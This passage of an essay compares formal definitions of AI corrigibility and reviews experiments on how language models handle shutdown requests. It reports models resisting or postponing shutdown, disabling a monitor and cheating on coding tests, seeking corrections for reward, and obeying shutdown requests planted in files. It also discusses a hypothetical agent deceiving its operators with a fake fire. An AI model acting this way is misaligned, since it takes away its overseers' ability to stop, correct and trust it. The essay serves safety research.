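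Thorstad's definition changes Thornley's in three ways. It covers any request to shut down, not just the press of a button. It applies only in stated circumstances. It also lets an agent cause its own shutdown, since that might be good in a catastrophe. Thorstad is examining arguments that AI threatens human survival, so he mainly considers circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The restriction makes sense for that purpose, but an agent that always obeyed in those circumstances would meet the definition even if it ignored every ordinary request to stop, and few developers would be happy with such an agent.

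### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi builds the conditions into what the agent tries to achieve. In the simplest case, an assistant can act, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either approves or shuts it down. The assistant gets a score on each of five objectives, in order of importance:

- Deference: 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
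- Access to the switch: a penalty for any change in how likely the switch is to work.
- Truthfulness: 1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve various other aims.
- Usefulness at its task.

Nayebi gives each objective a weight and adds up the results, with the weights far enough apart that safety always takes priority. If the weights are 150, 60, 50, 40 and 1, and usefulness ranges from −10 to 10, waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 150 = 300 points. The other objectives can change the total by at most 60 + 100 + 40 + 20 = 220 points, so the assistant always waits.

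Nayebi's first theorem is that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round is to wait, leave the switch alone and tell the truth. This follows fairly directly from how he sets up the scores. Measuring whether a statement is true or an action has a low impact is harder, and he leaves that to machine learning.

Two more theorems allow for small errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning. They put an upper bound on the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, first in one round and then over many.

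The theorem for many rounds covers only very short-sighted assistants. Let γ be how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible weighted usefulness. The margin for low impact is smaller than that objective's weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the three objectives ranked above it all weigh more. So γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1/8, which means γ must be less than 1/9. An assistant that plans a project lasting weeks has to give the next round more weight than that.

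Nayebi also asks whether such an assistant benefits people. In a single round, it does no harm on average if two further assumptions hold: the person always shuts it down when its action looks worse than doing nothing, and a shutdown isn't itself harmful on average. Without such assumptions, an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial, since it may obediently wait for approval from someone with poor judgment. Over many rounds, he also requires the assistant's usefulness in the worst safe case to be at least as great as the most it could achieve in one round. This requirement is hard to meet unless usefulness adds up over time.

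Finally, he proves that no program can determine, for every agent, whether it will ever violate his conditions. Like Rice's theorem, this result is no evidence that the definition is unclear. He also shows that a program can efficiently check whether an agent violates the conditions within a limited number of steps.

### Acting as if corrections had no effect

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if corrections sent through the proper channels did not change its goal. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by preventing or provoking a correction.

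Hudson also gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one. Engineers first let the agent refuse corrections without losing anything, so it has no reason to make sacrifices to prevent them. They then score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused corrections, even when the agent accepts them. Finally, they add a small bonus for accepting corrections.

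Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target but may get a shutdown request on the way. Going straight there is worth 10 if it refuses the request but only 5 if it accepts, because it then arrives only half the time. Making a detour to disable the signal is worth 8. The robot therefore refuses under the original goal. The new goal makes going straight there and accepting worth 10 plus the bonus, which is the highest score available, so the robot accepts.

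Hudson proves that this produces a corrigible goal without any loss of performance before someone requests a correction. The proof assumes that the original goal does not include its own preservation and, for the claim about performance, roughly that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The agent must also care only about the score for its present action, although that score can reflect distant consequences. The new goal does not discourage the agent from preventing corrections if it can do so without lowering its score. An extension covers agents that build other agents, but it assumes that someone can list the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

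The table shows what each definition requires.

| Requirement | General list (2015) | Button list (2015) | Thornley | Thorstad | Nayebi | Hudson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| Don't prevent the request | Implied | Yes | Yes | In stated circumstances | Yes | Yes |
| Don't provoke the request | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
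| Don't deceive people | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Left to the original goal |
| Repair safety measures | Yes | No | No | No | No, and penalises it | No |
| Build only corrigible agents | Implied | Yes | No | No | Yes, over many rounds | In an extension |

The definitions conflict directly on repairs. Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair a broken off switch, but Nayebi penalises any change in the switch's chance of working, so an assistant that repaired one would lose points. The wiki article treats repairs as part of a stronger form of corrigibility and leaves them out of its main definition, since people might prefer an AI that doesn't actively help them shut it down.

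### An agent that provokes its own shutdown

Suppose an AI agent runs a laboratory that stores a virus capable of killing almost everyone. The agent finds a fault in its own software that will make it release the virus at dawn. It can't fix the fault, and its operators haven't noticed. It could press its own shutdown button, tell the operators about the fault so that they press it, or trick them into pressing it by faking a fire.

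Thorstad's conditions allow all three, because they don't forbid an agent from causing a shutdown or lying. The general list of 2015 allows the first two but rules out the fake fire as deception. Thornley's conditions and the button list rule out all three. They even forbid the agent from telling the operators the truth to get the button pressed, though it could presumably mention the fault in a routine report.

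Nayebi's assistant loses points for switching itself off or faking a fire. It can report the fault, but it can also stay silent without losing points for truthfulness, because it has said nothing false.

Hudson's recipe scores each action as if the agent would refuse to shut down. Even an agent whose original goal was to protect people therefore gets no credit for the lives that a shutdown would save. Hudson also mentions another way of scoring, for agents that would sometimes want a correction. It assumes the agent will either refuse or accept, whichever serves the original goal better, so the agent could earn credit for reporting the fault.

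The definitions disagree about this case, though none of them is vague about it. They agree that an agent should stop when someone asks it to in an emergency. A pair of definitions such as Thornley's and Thorstad's is the closest thing to an independence result for corrigibility.

Even without the word "corrigible", people could still disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to cause its own shutdown. The reason to ban this is that an agent that gains from being shut down may try to bring it about. In one of Hudson's experiments, agents picked fruit in a simple grid world, and a supervisor corrected them for picking unripe fruit. When accepting a correction earned a large reward, agents often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went after supervised fruit in order to be corrected. A more capable agent might frighten people into shutting it down. Thorstad drops the ban because an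 agent might need to cause a shutdown to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who takes both dangers seriously could let the agent give truthful warnings but forbid it to provoke corrections or frighten people, so this case may lead to a better definition.

### Whether there is a simple core

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* suggests that a simple principle might lie behind all these conditions. Under this principle, the agent should understand that it is flawed, that its ways of correcting itself may be flawed too, and that the programmers are less flawed, so it should let them correct it even when that seems wrong to it. The article explains that an agent's uncertainty about its goal isn't enough, because the agent could work out everything its current theory implies about what the programmers want and then ignore them, even though the theory itself might be wrong.

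This idea leads to a sensible conclusion about the virus. An agent that distrusted its own judgment would report the fault and let the operators decide, and it wouldn't try to manipulate them with a fake fire. But the idea is imprecise enough that people could read it differently. For example, it is unclear whether such an agent should press the button if nobody answered the alarm before dawn.

Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, came to doubt that corrigibility could be defined independently of human values. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The valet could sway him by choosing which photographs go on top, so a corrigible valet picks a fair sample. In a harder case, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has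 only vague ideas about what makes one good, so almost anything the valet tells him will shape what he comes to value. Armstrong concludes that a powerful AI can't be fully corrigible in such cases without working out what the person really values, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so.

He has also said that he doesn't think a well-defined version of corrigibility exists for arbitrary agents dealing with one another, or even with people. His one exception is a version that judges an AI by how far it rigs the preferences people end up with.

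Replying to Armstrong's post, Christiano agreed that if there was a useful concept here, it had "definitely not been pinned down yet", but he thought that someone could pin it down. He suggested asking an AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, then checking its answer with further questions. He thought the AI would either answer honestly and change its behaviour when told to, or have to keep up an elaborate web of lies, with no blurry ground between the two. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, also emphasised motives. In his view, the valet may talk about administrative costs because the billionaire is frugal, but not to make his own job easier.

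Wei Dai replied with the example of an AI that tells no lies but has a biased understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for and against some moral view, and explains them so well that the user ends up convinced of something wrong. Dai asked whether the AI is supposed to be corrigible to the user as he was before the conversation or as he is now. Christiano chose the present user, and accepted that corrigibility doesn't protect people from moral mistakes of this kind. He wanted AI to influence people's values only in the ways they want.

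Christiano's answer makes the concept narrower and clearer, but it doesn't cover a user who has no idea how he wants his values to change. For that user, "the way he wants" may really be indeterminate, as Armstrong's example of the billionaire and his valet shows. That doesn't make corrigibility indeterminate when someone presses an off switch, since the billionaire's vague ideas about charity have no bearing on whether he wants the valet to stop.

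Max Harms, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. In an interview, he describes an AI that defers entirely to its operators, has no views about how the world ought to be, lets people modify it and doesn't mind being shut down. He fears that any larger goal, even a good one, would become distorted as the AI improved itself. His proposal works only if corrigibility is more than a list of separate habits, because an AI with no other goal would have nothing to guide it in cases the list didn't cover.

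According to Harms, no AI company is trying this. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for good values as well as acceptance of human oversight. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds seriously wrong, but it must not use lies or sabotage to resist correction. A model that followed these rules perfectly would be less deferential than the AI Harms wants.

### Testing trained models

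Experiments are needed to show whether a trained model fits a definition, since theorems can only show what follows from the definition. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) insert a shutdown request into a recording of an AI agent working on a programming task and see how a model responds. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or check whether the request comes from its operator. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests.

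Most models nearly always stopped. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" first.

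These figures depend partly on what counts as compliance. In the developers' sessions, 18.5% of the failures were responses in which the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but chose the option for postponing. Counting those as compliant would lower the failure rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%.

The models did worse when they couldn't check who had sent the request. Qwen's rate on the harder tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Biyani and colleagues also planted shutdown requests, which the models should have ignored, in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. So without a way to check, a model that readily obeyed its operator often obeyed strangers too. Dai's question of whom an AI should be corrigible to therefore matters even for an agent fixing software.

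A perfect score in these tests wouldn't show that a model was corrigible by most of the definitions. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, not goals a model might have picked up in training.

Other experiments let models interfere with the shutdown itself. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to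 shut down, or why. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

Hudson tested whether describing a corrigible goal in a prompt would change what models do. Three models had to write code to pass tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it noticed that they meant to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when the prompt gave them the corrigible version of the same goal. With that version they still cheated in about nine runs out of ten, as one would expect if corrigibility and good behaviour are separate.

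### Evidence for a single concept

Convergence would be one kind of evidence that corrigibility is a single concept. Church's and Turing's definitions of "effectively calculable", for example, turned out to apply to the same functions. The existing definitions of corrigibility aren't equivalent, since they disagree about the virus, but researchers who revised them separately might arrive at definitions that are. Another kind of evidence would be a proof that Arbital's central idea, stated exactly, implies most of the conditions in the table. The case would be stronger if the idea also settled the dispute over repairs in a way that both sides found reasonable.

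Experiments could provide evidence too. Researchers could train a model for one trait, stopping when its operator asks, and then test whether it also reports its own faults, leaves monitors alone, ignores strangers and doesn't seek shutdown. If these traits usually appeared together in many kinds of model, as blueness and softness do in bleggs, the word would mark a real pattern. If each trait needed its own training, corrigibility would look more like a list of separate traits. The researchers would have to use models that hadn't been trained on text about corrigibility, because a model could learn from that text which traits are supposed to go together.

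The results with planted requests are weak evidence that corrigibility is not a single trait. When models had no way to check who sent a request, those that were best at ignoring strangers were often worse at obeying their operators. But this may only show that the models couldn't tell operators from strangers, which a person reading unsigned notes wouldn't be expected to do either.

Even if all this evidence pointed to a single concept, people would still have to choose who may correct an AI and what they may change. Hudson warns that someone could use a corrigible system's designated channels to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves a few private interests. The system would accept the change, and by Hudson's definition it would be working properly.
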